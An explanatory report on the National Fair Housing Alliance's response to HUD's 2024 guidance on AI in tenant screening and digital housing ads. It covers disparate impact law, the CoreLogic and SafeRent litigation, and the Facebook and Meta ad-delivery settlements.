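# The National Fair Housing Alliance's response to HUD's 2024 guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing advertising

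## The law, the two HUD documents and the National Fair Housing Alliance

The Fair Housing Act is the 1968 federal law against housing discrimination. On May 2, 2024, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) released two documents on how the Act applies to landlords, screening companies, advertisers and online platforms, including when they use artificial intelligence. One covers the screening of applicants for rental housing (the screening guidance), and the other covers the advertising of housing and related credit through digital platforms (the advertising guidance). Both came from HUD's Office of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity and are dated April 29, 2024. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organization, had worked on both subjects for years. In *AI Innovation Explored*, her testimony to a House committee that July, NFHA's president, Rice (2024),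 cited the two documents as federal responses to harms that NFHA had been describing. Under the Trump administration, HUD withdrew the advertising guidance, effective September 17, 2025. The screening guidance is not on HUD's list of documents withdrawn that day.

### What the Fair Housing Act forbids

The Fair Housing Act, Title VIII of the Civil Rights Act of 1968, prohibits discrimination in home sales, rentals, loans and other housing-related dealings because of a person's race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or familial status (HUD, 2026). These seven traits are called protected characteristics. Familial status covers people who live with children under eighteen, people seeking legal custody of a child, and people who are pregnant. In 2024, HUD read "sex" to include sexual orientation and gender identity.

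The Act covers more than landlords. In its advertising guidance, HUD (2024) applied it to mortgage lenders, home insurers, property managers and the platforms that carry their ads. HUD wrote that anyone who plays a "substantial role" in a discriminatory housing outcome can be liable, even if they don't provide housing. This matters a good deal to software companies, but the legal support is modest. HUD cited a 2021 ruling from a Virginia trial court and a 2014 ruling from a federal district court in Florida.

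Intentional discrimination, also known as disparate treatment, means making a decision based on a protected characteristic or a proxy for one, such as a ZIP code that closely tracks race. It does not require malice. Rice told the committee that different treatment is enough, even where nobody meant to treat anyone worse, and gave the example of an AI model with race among its variables. HUD said that a decision based on a protected characteristic or a proxy is still intentional discrimination when a machine learning system makes it, in whole or in part.

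Disparate impact concerns policies that look neutral and that nobody adopted in order to discriminate. Such a policy is unlawful if its discriminatory effect is unjustified, and most of the argument in a real case is about whether the effect is justified. HUD set out a three-step test. First, the plaintiff (or HUD itself, in an administrative case) must prove that the policy has a discriminatory effect, either because it falls harder on a group the Act protects or because it perpetuates segregation. The defendant must then prove that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice, known as a less discriminatory alternative, would serve the same interest with a smaller discriminatory effect.

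In one of Rice's examples, a lender's model counts an applicant's arrest record. Arrests fall disproportionately on people of color, so a plaintiff can probably clear the first step. The lender must then justify using the record, and it loses at the second step because arrests do not predict default. If they did, the plaintiff could still win by showing that an alternative, such as rent payment history, predicts default as well with less of a racial gap. Showing the disparity alone is not enough. Rice's summary of the test is slightly more favorable to defendants than HUD's, because she says a policy fails at the second step if it "does not advance a legitimate interest", whereas HUD required the defendant to prove necessity.

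The Act also sets a stricter rule for housing ads. It bans any ad that indicates a preference or limitation because of a protected characteristic, and courts judge the ad by how an ordinary reader would understand it, regardless of what the advertiser intended.

Disparate impact claims rest on a 2013 HUD regulation, which set out the three steps, and a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, which held that the Act allows such claims. According to *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), a note by the law firm Nixon Peabody, the Court also named "safeguards" meant to prevent "abusive" cases. (Despite the note's title, HUD had only proposed to rescind the regulations.) During the first Trump administration, HUD tried to build those safeguards into a new rule, published in 2020. A federal court in Massachusetts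 blocked that rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD formally restored the 2013 version with minor changes. HUD could therefore write in 2024 that the 2013 framework had applied without interruption.

National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) describes the 2020 rule as narrowing plaintiffs' ability to bring a claim, and counts HUD's January 2026 proposal to repeal the regulation as the latest of four federal actions on the disparate impact doctrine since 2013. The doctrine's defenders include civil rights groups and the National Association of Realtors (NAR), a trade group for real estate agents, which opposed the 2026 proposal. NAR (2026) called disparate impact liability settled law and wanted HUD to keep using it to protect property rights, particularly against discriminatory local government policy.

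### What a guidance document can and cannot do

HUD's 2023 rule is a regulation, while the two 2024 documents are guidance. In guidance, an agency explains how it interprets the law or intends to use its discretion, without the notice and public comment that a binding rule normally needs. Guidance lacks the force of law and creates no rights, as HUD stressed in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), which covers the advertising guidance and seven other documents. A landlord did not break the law merely by ignoring the screening guidance, and a rejected applicant who sued would have had to prove a violation of the Act itself.

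Guidance can still change what people do. A screening company's lawyers could use it to learn how the office that enforces the Act would evaluate a scoring model, and a fair housing group could compare a landlord's written policy with it. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *HUD Publishes Notice Removing Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2026) describes the withdrawn documents as non-binding "benchmarks" for housing providers and advocates. A standing objection to this kind of influence, which HUD adopted in 2026, is that agencies sometimes use guidance to try to bind companies without the accountability that comes with rulemaking.

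HUD can withdraw guidance as informally as it issues it. It withdrew the advertising guidance in September 2025 and published the notice more than six months later. By contrast, it had to publish a proposal and take comments to repeal the disparate impact regulation.

### Why HUD wrote the two documents

HUD issued the two documents in response to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The order called on HUD to provide guidance against discrimination through automated tools in decisions about access to housing and in other real estate transactions. HUD (2024) gave this reason in its press release, and the documents are dated almost exactly six months after the order.

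HUD (2024) presented the screening guidance as fulfilling a commitment it had made in the White House's Blueprint for a Renters Bill of Rights, published in January 2023. HUD also linked both the screening and advertising guidance to a joint statement of April 4, 2024, in which it and other federal agencies pledged to enforce civil rights laws as technologies like AI became more common.

Officials described the documents as applying existing law to new tools. Adrianne Todman, then HUD's acting secretary, said HUD wanted private companies that use AI and algorithms to know how the Act applies to them. Demetria McCain, a senior official in the fair housing office, said the documents were meant for housing providers, tenant screening companies, advertisers and online platforms.

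Five advocacy organizations, not including NFHA, responded to the screening guidance the next day in a joint release. PolicyLink's *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies* (2024) lists contacts at the National Consumer Law Center, the National Housing Law Project, the National Low Income Housing Coalition, PolicyLink and Upturn. Ariel Nelson, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, called the guidance "a desperately needed clarification".

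### The National Fair Housing Alliance and its AI team

NFHA was founded in 1988 and is based in Washington. In 2024 Rice described it as the trade association for over 170 fair housing and "justice-centered" organizations across the United States and its territories. Many of these are local nonprofits that take complaints from people who believe a landlord, lender or insurer has discriminated against them. Local fair housing organizations and the Department of Justice processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, more than 55 percent of them related to disability, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The federal Fair Housing Initiatives Program partly funds the local groups' work, so NFHA's members have a stake in federal fair housing policy beyond any one guidance document.

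NFHA's work on AI grew out of its earlier challenges to automated credit and insurance scores. It reached settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate. The Prudential dispute, which produced a federal court decision in 2002, resembled a modern algorithm case. NFHA alleged that the company's insurance scoring model contributed to Black customers paying more for homeowners insurance than appropriate risk factors could explain. Rice recalled that NFHA's expert then found a way to get a less discriminatory outcome than Prudential's model gave. A plaintiff needs this kind of evidence at the third step of the disparate impact test.

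That background probably explains why NFHA defines AI so broadly. Its definition covers any computerized mechanism that finds patterns in data, performs analyses based on data, logic or fixed rules, or generates its own patterns. This includes a credit score built on hand-written rules. Rice said the purpose was to keep regulators from overlooking existing automated systems in housing and finance while they look at newer ones.

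According to Rice, NFHA set up a Responsible AI team of scientists, engineers, policy experts and lawyers because a lawsuit against Facebook over housing ads had made it clearer that the organization had to become a leader on technology. Data scientist Michael Akinwumi headed the team when Rice testified. The team works on equitable access, data privacy, explaining automated decisions, system reliability, and when a person should take over completely from an automated system. In 2022 Akinwumi, Rice and a colleague published a framework for auditing algorithms used in housing and lending. By 2026 Akinwumi was NFHA's Chief AI Officer and the head of its Responsible AI Lab.

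Rice also told Congress that NFHA had "advocated for and contributed to" the October 2023 executive order that led HUD to write the guidance, as well as the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The size of any part NFHA had in the order is hard to judge, because Rice named no provision that NFHA had shaped and HUD did not mention the organization in its press release.

### The July 2024 testimony

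Rice testified before the House Financial Services Committee on July 23, 2024, five days after a bipartisan working group of the committee had released a staff report on AI in finance and housing. Her 33-page written testimony covers eight kinds of system, from ad targeting and tenant screening to home valuation models and chatbots. It is NFHA's fullest known response to the two HUD documents, though it has only one paragraph on each. Rice neither criticizes the documents nor praises them outright, but she implies approval by introducing each one, after an account of the harms, as something a federal agency had done about them.

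Rice's first group of recommendations concerns the federal agencies that enforce the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending. She wanted all of them to state that discrimination by an AI model is illegal even when an outside vendor built the model. She also wanted them to check that financial institutions can detect discriminatory outcomes, specify which methods of testing models they accept, and hire people who can investigate models. Rice complained that the agencies had been in "learning mode" and had issued no guidance since asking the public about AI in March 2021. That complaint applies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the banking regulators, who had made that request, but not to HUD, which by July 2024 had done for screening and advertising roughly what Rice was asking of the others. HUD had also joined the April statement on enforcement,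 while Rice was still urging agencies that had not joined a similar statement in 2023 to issue their own.

Rice wanted Congress to pass binding law requiring companies to audit their systems for bias regularly, search for less discriminatory alternatives, and replace a discriminatory system with a fairer one. This goes well beyond HUD's three-step test, in which the plaintiff has to prove that a better alternative exists, usually without having seen the inside of the model. Rice's proposal would make the company that owns the model search for alternatives even if nobody had sued. She suggested Congress could ensure that companies use tools such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and NFHA's own auditing framework, so NFHA had an interest in that recommendation.

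Rice also said that people evaluated by automated systems should get an explanation in ordinary language and a notice of how to improve their result next time. They should own their personal data, consent to each use of it, and be able to opt out of automated screening without losing their chance at the home. She wanted a human alternative to always be available, and cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update that had grounded flights and disrupted hospitals four days before the hearing. She also asked for equitable broadband access, the release of more anonymized mortgage data to researchers, and training so that federal staff could test automated systems themselves.

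Rice also saw benefits in AI, and gave several pages to what it could do for fair housing, such as using rent payments and cash flow to assess borrowers with thin credit files, or searching zoning codes for provisions that keep people out. She described ways to reduce bias in a model before, during and after its training. One of them recalibrates a finished model's "decision thresholds for different groups". If the groups are racial, a housing provider that did this would be treating applicants differently by race, which is disparate treatment under Rice's own definition whatever the motive, and she did not resolve this conflict in her testimony.

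## Tenant screening: what NFHA asked for and what HUD wrote

### How a screening company reaches a recommendation

A landlord who uses a screening company sends it the applicant's personal details, and the company's software looks for matching credit, eviction and criminal records. Some of the data comes from datasets that aren't updated after purchase, so a case that a court later dismisses can still look open. The software then applies criteria, such as a credit score, and standards, such as a score above 700. The landlord gets a report, which may list the records, give a score or grade, or recommend accepting or rejecting the applicant. In the screening guidance, HUD (2024) described an industry of hundreds of companies that earns about a billion dollars a year.

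The landlord, the company or both may set the criteria, but the company decides which options the landlord can choose from. CrimSAFE, a criminal records product sold by CoreLogic, is a fairly simple tool of this kind. According to *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, the landlord chooses which offenses count, how serious they must be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE then searches records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reports any match.

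A machine learning system can also choose the criteria. Its developer supplies data on a group of people, some of whom were evicted, and the system finds the variables that correlate with eviction. It then screens new applicants on those variables. HUD noted that companies disclose little about what their advanced technology does, so it is hard to say how much of the market works this way.

### NFHA's case in 2023

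On February 28, 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) asked the public how background checks affect renters, including whether criminal and eviction records and algorithms "may be driving discriminatory outcomes" (FTC, 2023). *The CFPB and FTC Continue to Focus on Tenant Screening* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) also lists credit scores as a topic.

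NFHA replied on May 30. According to Rice, its comment cited research showing that screening for credit, eviction and criminal history most burdens people of color, immigrants, renters with disabilities and people who use federal housing vouchers. NFHA considered this particularly problematic when there is no evidence that the records predict whether someone will pay rent. It also warned that landlords increasingly rely on algorithmic models that may perpetuate bias and that make denials harder to understand.

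The point about prediction is the strongest legally, because a landlord whose rule has a discriminatory effect must prove that the rule is necessary. NFHA already had some support from the CFPB's 2022 market report. Rice cited its findings that nobody had independently verified how well screening reports predict anything, that the screening reports relied on outdated and erroneous data, and that they left out an applicant's record of paying rent.

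NFHA was more specific that July, when it wrote to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. NFHA's *Request for Input Regarding Tenant Protections for Enterprise-Backed Multifamily Properties* (2023) proposed that landlords with mortgages backed by the two companies avoid criminal history checks. A landlord who insisted on one should first check the applicant's finances, before charging any fee, and then give notice of the criminal check and its criteria. The landlord would need documented evidence that each criterion is necessary, which in NFHA's view ruled out arrests and misdemeanors. Anyone about to fail the criminal check should get an individual review of factors such as their age at the time of the offense, rehabilitation and history as a tenant.

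In November 2023, NFHA and five of its member groups asked the Second Circuit to hold that a screening company can violate the Fair Housing Act. In their brief, filed with Wu and Hinson's *Motion Information Statement* (2023), they argued that proprietary algorithms increasingly make landlords' decisions for them.

### What the screening guidance says

HUD said landlords are responsible for their rental decisions even when they outsource most of the screening. If the screening company acts as the landlord's agent, the landlord is also liable for the company's discrimination, even if the landlord didn't know about it. The company can be liable too, even though the landlord formally makes the decision. HUD thought that giving a score, a recommendation or an implied opinion about a record would often be enough to make the company liable, especially if it had helped choose or weigh the criteria.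 HUD cited two district court rulings, in cases against CoreLogic and SafeRent (the later name of CoreLogic's rental screening business). It acknowledged in a footnote that the CoreLogic plaintiffs had since lost at trial.

HUD then set out six principles for screening. Landlords should choose criteria relevant to whether an applicant will keep to the lease, and waive any that don't fit the applicant, such as a minimum income when someone else will pay the rent. They should use accurate records. Matching records by name alone is a known source of error, and it more often assigns a stranger's record to people with surnames common among Hispanic, Asian or Black people. Landlords should also follow their own policies, so one whose stated policy is to screen for felony convictions should not count a misdemeanor.

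The fourth principle is transparency. HUD wanted a written public policy, detailed enough for people to judge their chances before paying an application fee, and denial letters that give every reason. A letter denying someone because of a credit score should state the score required, the applicant's score and the service that supplied it. Applicants should also have a chance to challenge negative information, including by arguing that an accurate record is irrelevant to them. That goes beyond the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires screening companies to investigate claims that a record is inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the material on AI appears under the last principle, on designing and testing complex models.

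HUD was most skeptical about credit history. It knew of no research proving that a credit report or score predicts who will be a good tenant, and pointed out that credit scores estimate the risk of defaulting on a loan. Many households in financial trouble pay the rent before their other debts, but doing so generally doesn't raise their credit scores. Scores also differ widely by race and ethnicity. In August 2021 the median FICO score, the one most lenders use, was 727 for White people, 667 for Hispanic people, 627 for Black people and 612 for Native Americans. HUD advised against relying on credit scores where better financial information exists, such as when a public agency has already judged the rent affordable for a voucher holder.

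HUD cited a study of more than 3.6 million eviction court records from 12 states, in which 22 percent were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history. Black people are fewer than one in five renters but face over half of all eviction cases. HUD said landlords should disregard old cases and any that the tenant won, the parties settled or the landlord dropped. On criminal records, HUD mostly extended its 2016 and 2022 guidance to screening companies. A policy is overbroad if it counts arrests that led to no conviction, ignores the nature, severity or age of an offense, or gives the applicant no chance to show rehabilitation.

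### Machine learning

HUD warned that removing race from a model's inputs may achieve little, because a machine learning system can reweight the remaining factors and recreate the same outcome. It therefore recommended that screening companies check the model's results as well as its inputs. They should look for proxies, including combinations of factors that stand in for a protected characteristic, and compare error rates across demographic groups. The training data should represent those groups among both "good" and "bad" tenants, with statistical adjustments or synthetic data where real records are inadequate. Companies should then test whether the model accurately predicted past behavior, and keep testing as conditions change.

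HUD also preferred models that people can interpret, especially where they are nearly as accurate as the alternatives. It reasoned that a company that can't explain why its model rejects people may struggle to prove that the criteria are legally justified. But the guidance sets no numerical limit on disparities and doesn't require an outside audit or the publication of test results. HUD called its monitoring advice a "best practice".

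### How much of NFHA's case HUD adopted

| NFHA's position in 2023 | HUD's text in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of record weigh most on people of color and disabled renters | Agrees, with figures | Adopted |
| They also weigh on immigrants | Notes that recent immigrants may lack a US credit record | Adopted in part |
| Landlords with Fannie- or Freddie-backed loans should have to accept vouchers | Tells landlords to count vouchers when judging whether an applicant can afford the rent; states no duty to accept them | Softened |
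| Little shows that the records predict payment of rent | Agrees on credit scores; still allows relevant eviction and criminal records | Adopted for credit, softened otherwise |
| Opaque models make denials hard to understand | Recommends interpretable models and detailed denial letters | Adopted as advice |
| Landlords should avoid criminal checks | Warns against overbroad checks | Softened |
| Finances first, before any fee, and criminal record last | Wants the criteria public before anyone applies, but sets no order | Order left out |
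| No use of arrests or misdemeanors | Rejects arrests without conviction; no general bar on misdemeanors | Adopted in part |
| Individual review before a denial | Recommends it for credit and evictions too | Adopted and extended |
| Screening companies can be liable | Agrees | Adopted |

The overlap is considerable, but it is weak evidence that NFHA influenced HUD. None of the guidance's 116 footnotes cites NFHA, though they repeatedly cite the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), as NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices* points out. NFHA had addressed its 2023 arguments to other agencies and a court. On criminal records, some of the influence went from HUD to NFHA, which based its July proposal on HUD's 2016 guidance. That guidance had already rejected both the use of arrests and blanket bans on people with convictions. HUD may well have read NFHA's work,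 but it could have reached the same positions without it.

Rice described the screening guidance to Congress accurately but in little detail. She said that it covers the information an AI model should consider in rental decisions, and that applicants should get clear reasons for a denial and a chance to correct errors. Her description makes the guidance sound more focused on AI than it is, since only one of its six principles concerns complex models and HUD also meant it for landlords who do their own checks. She left out the two parts that helped NFHA most, on the liability of screening companies and the weakness of credit scores.

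### An invented example

In a made-up example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply to a landlord who rejects anyone with an eviction filing on record. The rule rejects 30 Black and 12 White applicants. A rule that rejects only people with recent eviction judgments would reject 14 Black and 9 White applicants and predict missed rent equally well.

At the first step, a rejected Black applicant shows that the filing rule turns away Black applicants two and a half times as often as White ones. A real plaintiff would need to show that this rule caused the gap, and would probably need an expert witness. The landlord must then prove that the rule is necessary to find tenants who pay. The landlord could easily lose here, because a filing shows only that an earlier landlord went to court. Even if the landlord has good evidence that filings predict missed rent, the applicant can still win at the third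 step by pointing to the judgment rule, which serves the same interest and cuts the gap from 18 percentage points to 5.

The judgment rule still rejects Black applicants about one and a half times as often. The landlord could defend the rule by proving it necessary, as long as nobody found a better one. The case is harder if the judgment rule predicts missed rent slightly less accurately than the filing rule. HUD said an alternative must serve the landlord's interest, but didn't say how much accuracy the landlord has to give up.

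### Objections from landlords and screening companies

The industry submitted its views to the FTC and CFPB on the same day as NFHA. The Consumer Data Industry Association's *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) called screening reports "a valuable tool" that helps landlords provide safe, clean and well-maintained properties. HUD accepted that landlords have a legitimate interest in tenants who pay and follow the lease. The disagreement is over whether the reports identify those tenants. NCLC asked whether screening companies had published any data or research showing that their current models are predictive. That seems the right question, although credit scores may still predict rent payment even though HUD knew of no study showing that they do. HUD exempted from its warning any alternative score designed for tenancy and proven to work.

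Landlords also have reason to distrust individual review because it gives staff more discretion. WinnResidential, the landlord in the CoreLogic case, hid detailed criminal records from on-site staff because executives feared that leasing commissions would influence them. Some screening companies advertise automation as less likely to discriminate. HUD answered that landlords must treat similar mitigating circumstances the same way for every applicant. That rule is sound but harder to check than a fixed cutoff. Review also takes time while an apartment sits empty, and HUD said only that disputes should be "relatively quick".

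The guidance also makes it hard to tell law from advice. HUD put both under one heading, "Requirements and Recommendations", and used "should" throughout. NCLC told lawyers that failing to follow the recommendations might be relevant in a private discrimination suit, so a landlord had some reason to see ignoring even the advice as a legal risk.

### CoreLogic and SafeRent in court

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. WinnResidential rejected him in April 2016 after CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, returned "Record(s) Found". The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo didn't learn this until December, and the charge was gone by April 2017. Mikhail moved in more than a year after the rejection. WinnResidential told a state commission that it didn't know the facts behind such findings because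 it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord made the decision.

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018 and lost their discrimination claims at trial in 2023. NFHA, the Justice Department and HUD's lawyers supported their appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urged the court to send the case back. On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit agreed with NFHA that the Act does not exempt any class of defendant, including screening companies. It still ruled for CoreLogic because the company had not directly caused the denial. WinnResidential had chosen which records counted, decided who could see them and rejected the application.

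The Second Circuit's ruling on CoreLogic makes HUD's account of liability look too broad, at least in the states the court covers (New York, Connecticut and Vermont). CoreLogic's CrimSAFE report included a "lease decision", the kind of output that HUD said would often be enough for liability. HUD had also told screening companies not to offer unlimited lookback periods. Arroyo similarly argued that CoreLogic should have restricted the landlord's options, but the court replied that federal law allows the company to report such records and that liability could not extend that far. Screening companies that follow HUD's advice to let landlords customize their criteria can now use that customization as a defense, though the landlords can still be liable.

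SafeRent's product gave applicants a score that Rice described as "ultimately unexplainable". A company that builds such a score can less easily claim, as CoreLogic did with CrimSAFE, that it merely filters records on a landlord's instructions. In July 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, which let the case proceed but did not decide whether SafeRent had broken the law. When HUD issued the screening guidance in April 2024, the parties had agreed to a settlement that the court had not yet approved. HUD cited the settlement's terms when suggesting that automated systems skip the credit check for voucher holders.

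NFHA brought its own case in May 2024. According to Rice, NFHA and other fair housing advocates alleged that Tenant Turner's software discriminates by race because it generates listings that say the landlord won't rent to voucher holders. The claim goes further than the guidance, which doesn't say that refusing vouchers is unlawful. Advocacy groups also face a new obstacle to suing in the Second Circuit. Following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, that court held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue CoreLogic because an organization can't create an injury by spending money to investigate and oppose a practice. NFHA's members there may now need a rejected applicant, or evidence of direct harm to their own services, to bring a similar case.

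## Housing ads on digital platforms: from the Facebook settlement to HUD's guidance

### NFHA's case against Facebook

In October 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers stop groups of users from seeing an ad. A landlord could use a ready-made list to exclude African Americans, Hispanics or Asian Americans. The list offered no way to exclude White users, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Facebook Settlement* (2019). A year later, ProPublica reported that Facebook still let housing advertisers exclude users by race. In March 2018, NFHA and local fair housing groups from New York, Miami and San Antonio sued Facebook in a federal court in New York.

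The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by both sides, describes objections to three features besides the race lists. Advertisers could select users by sex, age or interests associated with a protected characteristic, confine an ad to a small area, or use a tool called Lookalike Audience to find people who resembled their existing customers. The plaintiffs argued that targeting small areas and using the Lookalike tool could have an adverse impact on protected groups, so disparate impact was part of the dispute from early on.

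Facebook settled with NFHA and the plaintiffs in four related cases on March 19, 2019. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to create a separate process for housing, employment and credit ads. Advertisers using that process could no longer target by age, gender or ZIP code, or by anything that appeared related to a protected characteristic. The target area had to extend at least 15 miles from an address or city center. Facebook kept the Lookalike tool for these ads but agreed that the tool would ignore gender, age, religious views, ZIP codes and Facebook group membership. Facebook also agreed to let anyone search all current housing ads, including those aimed at other people, though this helps only people who know the search is available.

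Facebook said in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019) that it had already removed thousands of targeting categories but could do better. It paid the fair housing groups $1.95 million and gave them a $500,000 credit for ads, according to Inman's *Facebook unveils new housing ad controls, settles discrimination lawsuits* (2019). Facebook had earned $8.2 billion from ads in the US and Canada in the previous quarter, so the money mattered much less than the changes to the platform. NFHA also won the right to test the platform, meet with Facebook regularly and help train its staff.

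### The problem of ad delivery

Targeting determines who can see an ad. The platform's algorithms then select which of those people see it, a step called ad delivery. The settlement's only requirement on delivery was that Facebook work with researchers and advocates to study possible bias.

HUD wanted more than the settlement provided. It had filed its own complaint about Facebook's targeting and delivery in August 2018, and it charged the company with discrimination nine days after the settlement. The ACLU (2019) said the settlement would address many of the practices in HUD's charge, but HUD also claimed that Facebook's own mechanisms "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" (quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta reaches settlement regarding housing ads*).

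Research published that year supported HUD's concern about delivery. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran paired ads on Facebook with the same targeting, so that they could attribute differences in the audience to the platform. They found skews by gender and race even when the targeting was neutral. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit them with developing this method. Sapiezynski and others later audited the reformed Lookalike tool and found that its audiences were still biased. That was awkward for NFHA because its settlement had relied on removing inputs such as age and gender, and other online behavior can carry much of the same information.

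### The Justice Department's agreement with Meta

Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, chose to have a federal court decide HUD's charge, which brought in the Justice Department. The department sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to keep the targeting limits it had accepted in NFHA's case and stop offering the Lookalike tool's successor for housing ads. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System to reduce skew in delivery. Meta denied liability and paid $115,054. That was the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

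The system compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with the people who see it. Eligible people are those who fit the advertiser's choices and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with heavier users counting for more. Meta takes gender from user profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It then calculates, separately for gender and race:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

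In an invented example, the eligible audience is 30 percent Black, 20 percent Hispanic, 45 percent White and 5 percent other, but the ad's impressions (the times Meta displays it) are 20, 15, 60 and 5 percent. The gaps add up to 30 percentage points, and the variance is half of that, or 15 percent. Meta would have to move 15 percent of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

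Meta does this through the auction it runs whenever it can show a user an ad. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid times the user's estimated likelihood of acting on the ad, plus a quality score. The system raises or lowers the bid to bring the audience closer to the target. It uses aggregate measurements and doesn't receive individual users' race or gender.

In January 2023 the parties agreed on targets for ads with at least 1,000 impressions. Racial variance must be below 10 percent for 81 percent of these ads, and gender variance must be below 10 percent for 91.7 percent. The targets don't cover disability, religion or familial status, so an ad that rarely reaches parents could still pass.

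Imana and colleagues tested the system in 36 paired experiments. Meta can reject housing ads that lack a housing label, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as hair products, golf and universities. They ran each ad with and without the label, for a day, on a $20 budget. The audiences were lists of North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender. In all 18 tests of race, variance exceeded 10 percent without the label and was below 10 percent with it, including 15 tests where it was below 5 percent. Gender variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests without the label.

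These figures probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the labeled ads, which is bound to make those ads look close to target. The raw audience shares don't depend on this estimate. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the audience for the hair product ad when it had no label and 43 to 44 percent when it had a housing label. Meta says it voluntarily uses the same framework for employment and credit ads, but Black users still made up 55 to 60 percent of the audience when the ad had those labels.

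With the correction, labeled ads also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both of the groups being compared saw less of it. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

Some of the weaknesses are in the settlement itself. It measures delivery by impressions, not by people reached, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as evenly delivered. It also gives large and small campaigns the same weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions, so Meta could meet its target for 81 percent of ads while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues raised this as a possibility but did not show that Meta does it.

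Guidehouse, the outside reviewer that Meta pays under the settlement, checks Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations. But it works from data that Meta supplies, receives no cost data and runs no test ads. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026.

### HUD's guidance on targeting

The advertising guidance, which HUD withdrew in 2025, extended these concerns to housing-related ads on all platforms. HUD first addressed tools that sort users into categories, based on details users provide, such as gender or address, and traits platforms infer from purchases, movements or friends. It warned against using either kind of information to target ads by protected characteristics or proxies for them. Its examples of proxies included a user's census block, language, purchases of diapers and interest in culturally specific media.

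HUD said that an advertiser risks breaking the law by hiding a rental ad from families, even if the reason is that the building's pool might be dangerous for children. Targeting a protected group with an ad can be as harmful as excluding that group, for example when a lender markets high-cost loans only to people with limited English.

HUD was also concerned that showing different groups different versions of an ad could discourage some people or give them less information. A property manager might add "no criminal records!" and "good credit only!" to an ad for Black neighborhoods but leave both out of the version for White neighborhoods. Or a lender might show men its interest rates and tell women only that "getting a mortgage is easy!"

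HUD then turned to custom and mirror audiences. A custom audience is a list that an advertiser uploads or builds from people's past actions, and a mirror audience consists of users who resemble the people on such a list. In one HUD example, a real estate agent advertises a home to everyone who attended a nearby open house. If all the attendees were White, only White people can see the ad. A mirror tool may then add more White people because their online behavior is similar to the attendees'. The agent may have chosen the list for convenience, without thinking about race.

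### HUD's guidance on delivery and prices

HUD warned that a platform can deliver ads in a discriminatory way even when the advertiser targets them broadly. Its main example was a mortgage lender that targets an entire metropolitan area to avoid redlining (denying credit to particular neighborhoods). The platform predicts who is most likely to respond, using factors such as income, past interest in loan ads and whether friends and relatives have bought homes. It then shows the ad only in wealthier, Whiter neighborhoods.

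Diverse images may not help. If the lender makes versions of the ad with different families, the platform may show the version with a White family mostly to White users and the version with a Black family mostly to Black users. HUD cited research that found this pattern. HUD also noted that a system with more data on White users may predict their behavior with more confidence and show them certain ads more often.

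Ad prices can have the same effect. HUD cited research finding that showing ads to women often costs more than showing them to men, so an advertiser who simply wants cheap views can end up reaching only men. HUD added that charging advertisers more to reach a protected group could itself be discriminatory.

### The recommendations and the earlier settlements

HUD advised advertisers to choose platforms that manage these risks and to find out how the platforms do so before placing an ad. It also advised them to label housing ads correctly, check who is on the lists they upload, and monitor the results "to the extent possible".

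HUD told platforms to run housing ads through a separate process and to test the whole system regularly, for instance by running paired ads for equivalent homes at the same time and comparing the audiences. It said platforms should look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models and adopt them. It also said their algorithms should predict about equally well for different groups, and advertisers shouldn't pay more for a nondiscriminatory audience. Finally, HUD wanted platforms to document, keep or publish detailed information on their targeting and internal audits.

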